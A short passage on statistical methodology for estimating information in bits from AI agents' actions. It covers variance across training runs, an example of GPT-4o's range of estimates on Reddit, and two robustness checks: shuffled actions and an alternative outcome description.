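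For an estimate from data, readers also need to know the number of trials, the design of the decoder, any network that summarises the outcome first, and how much the result varies when researchers repeat the training. Song and colleagues used three training runs for each model and site. GPT-4o's estimates on Reddit ranged from 0.66 to 0.76 bits, so a difference of 0.05 bits between two models on that site would mean little.

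Two checks would reveal many of the errors described above. The first repeats the estimate with shuffled actions, which should give a value near zero. The second repeats it with another reasonable description, for example one that leaves out error messages. If this changes the ranking of the agents or states, the report should give both rankings and identify which differences between outcomes are responsible.
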